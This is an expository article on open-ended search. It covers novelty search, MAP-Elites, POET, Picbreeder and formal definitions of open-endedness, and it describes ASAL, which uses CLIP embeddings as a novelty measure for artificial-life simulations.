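# Foundation models as objectives for open-ended search, and the unexpected behaviours they may produce

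## Searching without a fixed goal

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods for continually producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. These things, called *artifacts*, may be images, simulated creatures, training tasks or computer programs. The methods grew out of evolutionary computation and artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. They are based on natural evolution, which produced flight and the human brain though neither was a target. Since 2023, researchers have begun to use foundation models to decide which artifacts are new or interesting enough to keep. Foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. It is not obvious that these models choose well, or that anyone can foresee what such a search will produce.

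Most open-ended methods build on evolutionary search, which repeats three steps. The program makes randomly altered copies of existing candidates (variation), measures each copy (evaluation) and picks the parents of the next round (selection). The measure is usually a *fitness function*, a formula that scores progress towards a goal. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered in fifteen seconds. The program discards low scorers, and after many thousands of trials the remaining robots may walk quite well.

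An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps only its current population, so discarded candidates are lost. Open-ended methods usually add an *archive*, a stored collection of earlier artifacts. The program compares each new artifact with the archive to check whether it has already produced something similar. In many systems the archive also supplies parents, so the search can return to a much older artifact and continue from there. An artifact's *lineage* is its chain of ancestors.

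### Why aiming at the goal can fail

Using a fitness function to guide a search means assuming that better-scoring candidates are closer to the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate how this can fail with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips the fingers harder the more someone pulls. To escape, the person has to push their fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. An objective is *deceptive* when it steers the search away from the solution like this.

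Walking robots have the same problem. The first random controllers all fall over, and a formula that rewards distance favours the robot that topples furthest forward. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically and then falls on the spot has half of a walking gait, but it scores badly and is discarded. It was a *stepping stone*, an artifact valuable mainly because it leads to later ones. The problem tends to get worse as goals become more ambitious, because people know less about what leads to them. Researchers have tried to avoid deception by protecting variety in the population or by training in stages of increasing difficulty, but such stages only work if somebody already knows the stepping stones.

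### Novelty search

The same two researchers had already proposed a more radical answer. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced novelty search, which drops the objective and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The researcher first chooses a *behaviour space*, a short list of numbers that describes what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, the list can be the two coordinates of the place where it stopped. The novelty score of a behaviour $x$ is then its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

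$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ closest behaviours in the archive and the current population, and the researcher chooses $k$ by experiment. A candidate whose score passes a threshold enters the archive.

Suppose an archive holds three robots that stopped at 0, 1 and 10 metres along a straight corridor. Let $k$ be 2, and ignore the current population. A new robot that stops at 2 metres has its nearest neighbours at distances 1 and 2, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 6 metres has its nearest neighbours at distances 4 and 5, so it scores 4.5 and is more likely to become a parent. An exit at 3 metres would not change these scores, because the formula has no term for the exit. Adding the 6-metre robot to the archive lowers the scores of later robots that stop near it. One that stops at 6.5 metres would then score 2 instead of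 4.5.

In the 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley tested different reward schemes on one algorithm, which evolves small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them. One maze had dead ends that ran close to the exit. Rewarding nearness to the exit solved it in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting parents at random (4 of 40). Novelty search solved it in 39. Novelty search also did better on a simulated two-legged robot, though by a smaller margin. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those selected on distance.

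The search does not wander forever among useless behaviours, partly because walls and physics limit which behaviours are possible, and partly because the networks start simple, so simple behaviours run out first and anything new has to be more complex. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general. One reason is that it has no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one.

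### MAP-Elites and POET

Quality-diversity search restores that pressure. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) describes such algorithms as looking for the best performer in each behavioural niche. The standard example is MAP-Elites, described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The user picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as height and weight, and divides the range of features into a grid. Each cell holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight, called its *elite*. The program picks an elite at random, mutates it, measures the offspring and finds its cell. If the cell is empty or the offspring outperforms the current elite, the program stores the offspring there. A heavy robot therefore never competes with a light one, and the whole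 grid serves as the archive. When Mouret and Clune traced the lineages of four elites, the ancestors often came from distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if stepping stones seldom resemble what they lead to. In the same preliminary experiments, on a small pattern-recognition task, MAP-Elites also found a better single best network than an algorithm that selected for performance alone. Mouret notes that quality-diversity search requires a large number of evaluations.

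MAP-Elites searches for solutions to a problem that a person has set, whereas the program in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) also invents the problems. Each problem is an obstacle course paired with its own two-legged walker. Starting from flat ground, POET mutates courses whose walkers are doing well. It admits a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. Every walker keeps training on its own course, but POET periodically tries each one on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and after POET moved that walker back to flat ground, it went on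 to score 349, against 309 for the shuffler. Without such transfers, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. Training from scratch on courses that POET had invented also failed badly. The best scores on three of them were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where a pass was 230, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the first obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. That comparison somewhat favours POET, since Wang and colleagues could only pick courses that it had already solved. The range of possible courses is also limited, with only five obstacle settings, each with a maximum. A follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the balance between creativity and optimisation as still unsettled in the original.

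### Picbreeder

All three methods use a formula to select, whereas Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley and his students opened in August 2007, relied on people. In the procedure described in *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011), a visitor saw fifteen images, clicked on the ones they liked and got a new set bred from those. After some rounds the visitor could publish a favourite, and anyone else could *branch* it, meaning continue breeding from it. A small neural network produced each image by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Mutation altered the network and sometimes added to it, so images could become more intricate over time.

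Branching solved an old problem with this kind of software, which is that a single user normally gets bored and gives up after 10 to 20 generations. The average published Picbreeder image had about 151 generations behind it, and 88.1% of the images descended from another published one. By August 2010 the site held more than 7,500 images, including faces, animals, landscapes and planets. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 after seven years. But ten users had published over half of the top-rated images, and one enthusiast had published more than 2,500 images.

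Picbreeder is famous mostly for how people arrived at these pictures. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes how Stanley was playing with the site in 2007 when an image of an alien turned into a race car, which he had not been looking for. The most famous image, a skull, took 74 generations and passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Secretan and colleagues found the same pattern in the ratings, where most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. This is a good reason to keep every image.

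Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested this experimentally in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They took six images that Picbreeder users had bred and made each one the target for the same algorithm. A computer, instead of users, selected the images most like the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it (of 20) |
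|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

They argue that a better measure of likeness would not have helped, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and an accurate measure would have thrown them out even faster. Even the successful runs ended with networks that were much larger than the originals and patched together piece by piece.

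The researchers chose the skull after somebody had found it, and they say that a person who set out to breed it again from scratch would almost certainly fail, so the experiment does not show that people are better at hitting a target. Picbreeder's users reliably found interesting pictures but could not produce a particular one on demand. Later methods have also come closer to the targets. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, report that quality-diversity search helps, and that gradient descent, which gradually adjusts all the numbers in a network of fixed layout to reduce the error, works well. They nonetheless call Picbreeder "the canonical exemplar of human-driven open-ended search", and have rebuilt it with AI agents in place of the users. Picbreeder appeals to researchers partly because it left a record of who bred each picture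 and from which earlier ones, so they can study the discoveries step by step.

### Where hand-written novelty breaks down

A Picbreeder user can tell a face from a smudge, but a distance formula measures only how much two lists of numbers differ, and they can differ in endless ways that nobody cares about. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls from their maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could move into the empty space outside, each in a slightly different direction, and all of them counted as new. Rewarding nearness to the exit did no better, solving the maze in 2 of 100 runs. The closed maze has a milder form of the same problem, since a search can keep producing robots that stop very slightly away from where earlier robots stopped.

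The obvious fix is a better description of behaviour, though the choice of description sometimes matters surprisingly little. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, the search still solved the closed maze. But when they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in quite different corridors looked alike, success fell to 11 runs in 40. The method gives no way to tell beforehand which description will work. A sensible one is easy to guess for a maze but much harder to guess for pictures or computer programs. A search that measured the novelty of images pixel by pixel, for example, would keep rewarding random static indefinitely, because each new screen of static differs from the earlier ones at almost every pixel.

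In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) regard this as a general weakness of attempts to write down what is interesting, and connect it with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Filtering by difficulty, as POET does, removes impossible and trivial tasks but leaves many tedious ones. The paper's example is a household robot that keeps learning to lay out the silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so the robot never moves on to anything else.

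### Foundation models and embeddings

People can make the missing judgement, but not millions of times. Foundation models are a possible substitute. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, on very broad data, and others then use it for many purposes. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. An image-text model learns from captioned pictures which words go with which picture.

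These models learn to represent each text or image as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often hundreds long, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Two photographs of dogs may share almost no pixels and still have nearby embeddings. Researchers often compare embeddings by *cosine distance*, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Because an image-text model puts words and images into the same space, a program can also measure how far an image lies from the word "car". Earle and colleagues do this with 1,824 object names to see how many recognisable things an archive of images contains.

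Foundation models can guide an open-ended search in two ways. A researcher can keep the novelty formula but replace the hand-picked behaviour space with a model's embeddings, so that distance depends more on what a picture shows than on its pixels. Alternatively, the researcher can describe the candidates to a language model in words and ask which are worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues took the second approach, arguing that the training text is full of people writing about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on it should have absorbed some of that sense. Either way, researchers no longer have to define interestingness by hand, but the model's implicit definition depends on its training data and is much harder to inspect than a formula.

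## What makes a system open-ended

It is debatable whether POET or a novelty search in a closed maze is open-ended, because POET can vary only five obstacle settings and the maze search eventually runs out of new places to stop. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed one under which a system's open-endedness depends partly on the observer. *ROTATE* (2025) applies this definition to a method for training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners, and *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on it.

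### Novelty and learnability

Suppose a system produces a sequence of artifacts. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, an observer predicts a later one, number $T$. The *loss* $\ell(t,T)$ measures how wrong that prediction is. Because the system's output may be partly random, the definition uses the expected loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$, the average over many runs of the same system.

The artifacts are *novel* to this observer if

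$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, if the observer's knowledge is frozen at any moment, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer would find even harder to predict. Easier ones may come in between.

The artifacts are *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

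The second condition is that, for any given artifact, an observer who has seen more of the history predicts it better. A system is open-ended for an observer if and only if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues present this as a formal version of the researcher Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises people "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

A simple loss that meets both conditions is $\ell(t,T)=1-t/T$:

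| Artifacts seen ($t$) | Artifact predicted ($T$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

The system is novel because an observer who stops watching after ten artifacts predicts the hundredth less well than the twentieth. The same holds for any other pair of later artifacts, since the loss, $1 - t/T$, rises with $T$. The system is learnable because watching more artifacts lowers the loss. Watching forty more, for example, reduces the loss on the hundredth from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss never reaches 1, so an open-ended system need not become unpredictable without limit. The conditions concern only the direction of change, so the increases in loss can be arbitrarily small.

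Pure noise is not open-ended because it lacks novelty. For example, an observer watching screens of random static might gradually learn how often a pixel is white, with a loss of $0.5+1/t$ after $t$ screens. After ten screens, the loss is 0.6 for both screen 20 and screen 100, so the later screen is no harder to predict. Endless repetition of one image lacks both novelty and learnability. Once the observer has seen the image and expects it again, the loss is zero for every later artifact, and further watching cannot reduce it.

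### Static, mice and memory

A pixel-based novelty score fails on television static. Hughes and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing average losses. They say a television showing static stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, but by their formula it was never novel, because every screen comes from the same distribution. In practice nobody knows the true averages, so they suggest that researchers may have to estimate the noise and subtract it. They also consider a television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

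The paper's main illustration is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could never grasp the principles behind them. An aerospace engineering student finds them new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for the student. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of the field would understand the designs but might find nothing new in them.

AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, is a similar case. Experts find new strategies in its successive versions and can improve by studying them. An average player eventually finds its play too strange to learn from, and an observer who already knew the perfect strategy would never see anything new.

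Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more complex Wikipedia articles. For a while each article helps with later ones, but eventually the reader's memory fills up. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, however many articles they have read. The system then stops being open-ended for this reader. To handle such limits, Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that remain open-ended indefinitely from those that do so only up to a *time horizon*. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its time horizon is about a month of training, after which the novelty of its behaviour began to level off.

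Any closed, finite, deterministic system has a horizon of this kind. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) studies cellular automata, rows of black or white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its neighbours. A row of $w$ cells has $2^w$ possible patterns. Each pattern determines the next, so the row must start repeating itself within $2^w$ steps. With ten cells that is 1,024 steps, after which an observer who remembers the sequence can predict every later pattern. With 100 cells, the upper limit is about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Most rules repeat far sooner, but a finite system can still take longer to repeat than anyone could watch it.

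Adams and colleagues prefer a definition that doesn't depend on an observer. They call part of a larger system open-ended if it continues past this limit without repeating and follows a path that no fixed rule could have produced in isolation. Both conditions require an outside environment that changes the rules. They added the condition about the path partly because nobody could wait long enough to check for repetition in a realistic system. They tested three kinds of changing rules. Rules that depended on the row's own current pattern worked best, and only these remained as open-ended when the rows got longer.

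### Novel, learnable and dull

Hughes and colleagues say that interestingness, which the conditions do not mention, enters through the observer's choice of loss. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers cares about the methods, not the font, so the student's loss should count errors about methods and ignore errors about fonts. The observer has to fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent better ones and call the system open-ended because of those.

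This makes the definition depend heavily on the choice of loss. Consider a program that starts with one random digit and adds another at each step, so that its hundredth artifact is a string of 100 digits. An observer who has seen ten artifacts knows the first ten digits of every later string. If the loss is the share of digits that the observer cannot yet fill in, it is exactly $1-t/T$. The program therefore passes both tests, even though it only adds random digits. It also passes Hughes and colleagues' alternative definition, which is based on data compression, because later strings take more space to store and knowing more of the history reduces that space. They could fairly reply that nobody who finds random digits boring would choose this loss. But then the choice of loss determines what counts as interesting, and making that choice is much the same problem as choosing a behaviour space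 for novelty search.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to count only information that helps the agent earn more reward. Their setting is the *bandit* problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, like the levers of slot machines, without knowing how much each one pays. They define the *bit-equivalent* of an average reward $\rho$ as

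$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho}\ \mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the chosen action and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average payout. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\theta;A)$ measures how much the choice depends on those facts. $B_\rho$ is thus the least an agent must know about its environment to earn $\rho$. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time.

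Most textbook bandits do not meet the definition. With eight slot machines, for instance, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so the useful information runs out. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that does meet it. It has infinitely many switches, each of which adds a fixed amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts vary randomly around −1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on, and the agent must find out which. There are always more switches to test, and what the agent learns about them keeps increasing its reward. The definition rules out the random digits, but it requires a numerical reward. Picbreeder has none, so applying the definition there would require inventing a score for pictures.

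Another difficulty is that a search has to decide where to spend its computing time before it knows what it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review several ways to measure how interesting something is to a learner. Rewarding what has appeared rarely leads the learner to visit everything equally often and then stagnate. Rewarding prediction error keeps it watching static. Better measures record how much the learner has gained, for example how much it can now shorten its description of all the data it has seen, which they call *compression progress*. The random digits would soon yield no progress, because no digit helps to shorten the description of the rest. But measures of gain are available only after the learning has happened.

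Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interestingness as *expected* compression progress. They prove, under certain assumptions about which data are likely, that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same trend in experiments on three simple models of computation. On this view, a search should favour things that have recently led to compression progress. They also doubt that a language model can simply judge what is interesting, because it estimates what a person would want to learn next, and an artificial learner may make progress on different things.

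### Definitions from artificial life

Older definitions describe what an evolving population does, without reference to an observer. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) starts from a rough definition, "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that artificial life researchers largely agree on two hallmarks, a continuing supply of *adaptive* novelty and continuing growth in complexity, but agree less about what produces them. "Adaptive" restricts the count to novelty that is useful to the organisms, so a string of random digits would not qualify. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) treats open-endedness as a matter of degree, with systems ranging from not open-ended at all to very strongly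 so.

Such criteria may be easier to meet than they sound. In 2019 Hintze claimed that a simple evolving program satisfied every requirement anyone had proposed. He concluded that the field should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity and stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, welcomed the call for better definitions but disagreed that the field should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake. If a simple program does meet all the requirements, they are probably too weak.

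Banzhaf and colleagues also offer a stricter definition, summarised in Stepney's *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025). It classifies novelty by how it affects the researcher's model of the system. In POET, a course with taller stumps would be *variation*, since the model already allows for stumps of different heights. A kind of obstacle not in the model would be *innovation*. Something that the concepts of course and walker could not describe would be *transformation*. Only a system that keeps producing innovations and transformations is open-ended. Stepney points out that this excludes many simulations, because their code fixes the space of possibilities at the start. Programs that rewrite their own code might qualify.

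The two definitions classify POET differently. Under the observer-based definition of Hughes and colleagues, it is open-ended until its walkers can handle every possible terrain, because its mutations keep producing new courses and are small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it will be like. Under the stricter definition, POET is not open-ended, because it only explored a space that its programmers had laid out, however surprising the courses were. The observer-based definition is more useful for comparing systems that exist today, since nearly all of them would fail the stricter one. The advantage of the stricter definition is that its results don't depend on what an observer knows or remembers.

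### Whether anyone can measure it

Stepney and Hickinbotham argued in 2023 that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than only trying to quantify it. Any measure depends on a model of what the system consists of and which properties matter. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will miss what is new. For example, a measure of chemical variety designed for early life would not capture birdsong. Stepney's later overview adds that the measuring tools would have to be open-ended themselves. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, raises a similar problem with most definitions of open-endedness, which require researchers to name the relevant entities and dimensions in advance.

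Hughes and colleagues reply that the question becomes objective once the observer is specified. Researchers could show people more or less of a system's history and test how well they predict what comes next. A language model or a learning algorithm could also serve as the observer. Because the observer keeps learning, its model of the system can change along with the system. This answers part of the objection, but the loss still has to stay fixed. If the loss compares walkers only by their gait, it will not register any signals they begin sending to each other. Similarly, an observer that receives artifacts only as a foundation model's embeddings will miss anything the embeddings may leave out.

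Researchers in artificial life have continued to build tests despite the objection. Channon and colleagues describe Channon's procedure, which combines five methods of analysis and looks for trends in adaptive novelty, accumulated adaptive success, diversity and complexity. Stepney and Hickinbotham themselves took measurements of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are small programs, in which an arms race with parasites had produced a series of innovations. They began with general measures and then wrote specific ones for some of the innovations they found. They seem to object specifically to relying on a single measure chosen beforehand.

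No measurement can permanently settle whether a system is open-ended, because the novelty condition requires that there always be a later artifact that is harder to predict, and a finite run cannot confirm that. A researcher can report only that the system had not levelled off when the run ended.

### The argument that superhuman AI needs it

Hughes and colleagues wrote their definition in support of a larger claim, that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

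1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses them this broadly must be able to invent as well.
3. For people to benefit, the inventions must be new to them, and they must be able to learn from them.
4. A system that keeps producing such inventions is open-ended for human observers.

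They also argue on practical grounds that current training methods will not produce open-ended systems. A foundation model learns from a fixed collection of data, so an observer who could model that collection would eventually find nothing new in the output. In principle, a large enough collection might teach a model how to make discoveries. But people seldom keep clear records of how ideas develop and fail, and open-ended discovery requires a system to keep adapting to what it has already produced. They therefore expect the fastest progress to come from combining foundation models with open-ended algorithms that gather new evidence, as scientists do.

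The first argument does not seem to fully support its conclusion. An AI could outperform every living person at every task and then stop improving. It would be superhuman by the definition in the first step, but its output would eventually stop being novel. Superhuman ability also doesn't guarantee that people can learn from the results. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might keep finding its own work open-ended after humans no longer could, and they regard human observers as the ones who matter for safety. The argument is more convincing as a description of the superhuman AI that people should want than as a claim about every possible superhuman AI.

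The paper mentions two exceptions to the practical argument. Developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it produced by the models' own interactions with people and the world. A model also responds to whatever text it receives, so it could in principle recombine ideas indefinitely if something outside it checked the results. Both exceptions have become more important since 2024. Sheth and colleagues describe how developers increasingly build foundation models into agents that explore, use tools and improve over long periods. Hughes and colleagues predicted that gains from scaling training on existing data alone would soon level off, but these agents are not a clean test of that prediction because they already combine the two ingredients.

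Open-endedness alone is not enough to produce superhuman AI, even if superhuman AI requires it. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as open-ended, though it could only play Go. A system can also keep surprising and teaching experts for a long time and still have weaknesses within its own game. Other researchers searched for weaknesses in re-creations of AlphaZero and found ways to beat them at Go that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

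## Measuring novelty with a pretrained model's embeddings

Artificial life researchers have used embeddings in the novelty formula to search a *substrate*, a family of simulations that work the same way but have different settings. The program looks for settings that produce varied or unusual pictures.

### The Innovation Engine

Researchers were using trained networks for selection before the current foundation models existed. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built the Innovation Engine to automate what Picbreeder's users had done. Lehman, Risi and Clune describe it in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*. The same kind of small network as on Picbreeder produced the images, and MAP-Elites ran the search. A network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, replaced the users. Each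 category was one cell of the MAP-Elites grid, and an image's score in a cell was the network's confidence that it belonged to that category. A mutated version of an image from the banana cell could therefore take over the basketball cell and become the ancestor of images that scored higher there.

Many of the images resembled creative depictions of real objects, and the work won an award at a university art show. Lehman and colleagues then extended the method to three-dimensional objects. They rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so an object had to look right from every angle to score well. In a user study, they found a link between the network's confidence and people's ability to recognise the objects. According to *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), the approach has also produced interesting sounds.

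The Innovation Engine could search only within 1,000 categories, so an image unlike anything in them had no cell of its own, however striking it was. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the system's criteria for what is interesting, and why, stay fixed. The network may also rely on incidental features. Lehman and colleagues let the background colour evolve along with the object, because a network whose training images nearly always show fish in water might recognise a fish only against blue. A confident label also doesn't guarantee a recognisable picture, as *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) had already shown with evolved images.

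### How ASAL works

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, drop the list of categories and use embeddings directly. Their method, ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life), has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a substrate.
2. The program picks a setting, written $\theta$, which determines how the simulation starts, how it changes at each step and, where necessary, how to draw it.
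3. The program runs the simulation and renders its state as an image at one or more times $T$.
4. CLIP, an image-text model, turns each image into an embedding.
5. The program scores the embeddings, changes $\theta$ and tries again.

ASAL can use any substrate that can be drawn as an image. Kumar and colleagues tried five:

| Substrate | What it simulates | What the search can vary |
|---|---|---|
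| Life-like cellular automata | A grid of live and dead cells that change according to their neighbours | The rule |
| Lenia | A smooth version of such a grid, with continuous space, time and cell values | 45 numbers for the rule and 3,072 for the starting pattern |
| Neural cellular automata | A grid in which a neural network updates each cell from its surroundings | The network's weights |
| Boids | 128 bird-like objects that each steer left or right according to 16 nearby ones | The weights of the network that steers them all |
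| Particle Life | 5,000 particles of six types that attract or repel each other | The strengths of attraction and repulsion, and how close the particles can get |

Life-like automata are the simplest of the five. Each cell has eight neighbours, of which zero to eight can be alive. For each of these nine counts, a rule specifies whether a dead cell comes alive and whether a live cell survives. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices, so there are $2^{18}=262{,}144$ rules. One is Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive and a live cell with two or three survives. Lenia and neural cellular automata are more expressive, and *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) describes their patterns as increasingly lifelike, resembling organisms and ecosystems.

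Researchers have mostly explored such substrates by hand, which is slow because a simulation's behaviour is hard to predict from its settings. In one test, Kumar and colleagues gradually changed the settings of one Boids simulation to those of another. The simulations in between looked disordered and resembled neither.

### Three objectives

ASAL scores the embeddings in three ways. Let $z_T(\theta)$ be the embedding of the image at time $T$, scaled to length 1. The inner product $\langle a,b\rangle$ of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals one minus their cosine distance.

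The *target* objective looks for a simulation that matches a description:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[\langle z_T(\theta),\,p_T\rangle\big]$$

$p_T$ is the embedding of the text prompt for time $T$, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ averages over the times that have a prompt. With one prompt for the final image, an evolutionary optimiser tested 16 settings per round for 10,000 rounds. It found simulations in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life that looked like what the prompts described. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the limits of the substrate, not the optimiser, often caused failures. For example, "a caterpillar" appeared in Particle Life only with at least 1,000 particles.

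A researcher can also give a sequence of prompts. Kumar and colleagues did this with neural cellular automata, training the update rule by gradient descent. They say the rule trained on "one cell", then "two cells", inherently enables self-replication. The target objective is still a fitness function with a goal, so it can be deceptive. ASAL's other two objectives have no target.

The *open-endedness* objective looks for a simulation that keeps departing from its own past:

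$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\langle z_T(\theta),\,z_{T'}(\theta)\rangle\Big]$$

For each frame, the program finds the most similar earlier frame of the same simulation and notes how similar it is. The score is the average of these similarities, so lower is better. Suppose each embedding has only two dimensions, so that an angle describes it completely:

| Angles of three successive frames | Second frame's closest match | Third frame's closest match | Score |
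|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0°, 10°, 0° | 0.985 | 1 | about 0.99 |

In the upper row, the third frame is 60 degrees from the second and 120 degrees from the first. The formula uses the closer frame, which gives a cosine of 0.5. In the lower row, the simulation barely changes and then returns to its starting picture, which gives a cosine of 1. A simulation that keeps alternating between two very different pictures also scores badly. If it switches between 0 and 90 degrees over 32 frames, only the second frame is new, so the score is 30/31, or about 0.97.

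Minimising this score is the same as novelty search with cosine distance, $k=1$ and an archive that holds only the simulation's own earlier frames.

The *illumination* objective looks for a whole set of simulations that differ from each other:

$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\}=\arg\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta,T}\Big[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\langle z_T(\theta),\,z_T(\theta')\rangle\Big]$$

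This search compares each simulation with the nearest other simulation in the set, so one that quickly freezes into an unusual pattern can be useful, even though it would score very poorly for open-endedness. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 rounds, it adds 32 mutated copies and then removes the least novel simulation 32 times, measuring novelty by the average distance to the two nearest neighbours.

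### Why static stops counting as new

Two frames of random black and white static on a 64 by 64 grid differ at about half of their 4,096 cells. If white is 1 and black is −1, their inner product after scaling is close to 0. Endless static would therefore get a pixel-based open-endedness score near 0, much better than the 0.5 in the example above.

CLIP's training does little to separate the two frames. It teaches the model to place a picture near its own caption and away from the captions of other pictures. Details that captions never mention have little influence on the embedding. A caption for static would not list which dots are white, and the same few words, such as "television static", would suit both frames. Their embeddings should therefore lie close together, and a long run of static should score near 1.

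Kumar and colleagues describe the embedding as a stand-in for how a person would represent the image, which makes CLIP the observer. But their score measures novelty and not learnability, so a television that kept switching between unrelated channels would score highly.

ASAL depends on the substrate to rule out such cases, since a short fixed rule cannot easily produce a series of unrelated scenes. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most expressive substrate would set every pixel of a video separately, but would be useless for studying how complex patterns arise from simple parts.

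No simulation can keep a low score forever. An embedding has a fixed number of dimensions, so only a limited number of directions can all be at least, say, 60 degrees apart. In a long enough run, later frames must eventually fall close to earlier ones. With hundreds of dimensions, that limit is enormous and hardly matters for the 32 frames that Kumar and colleagues compared in each run.

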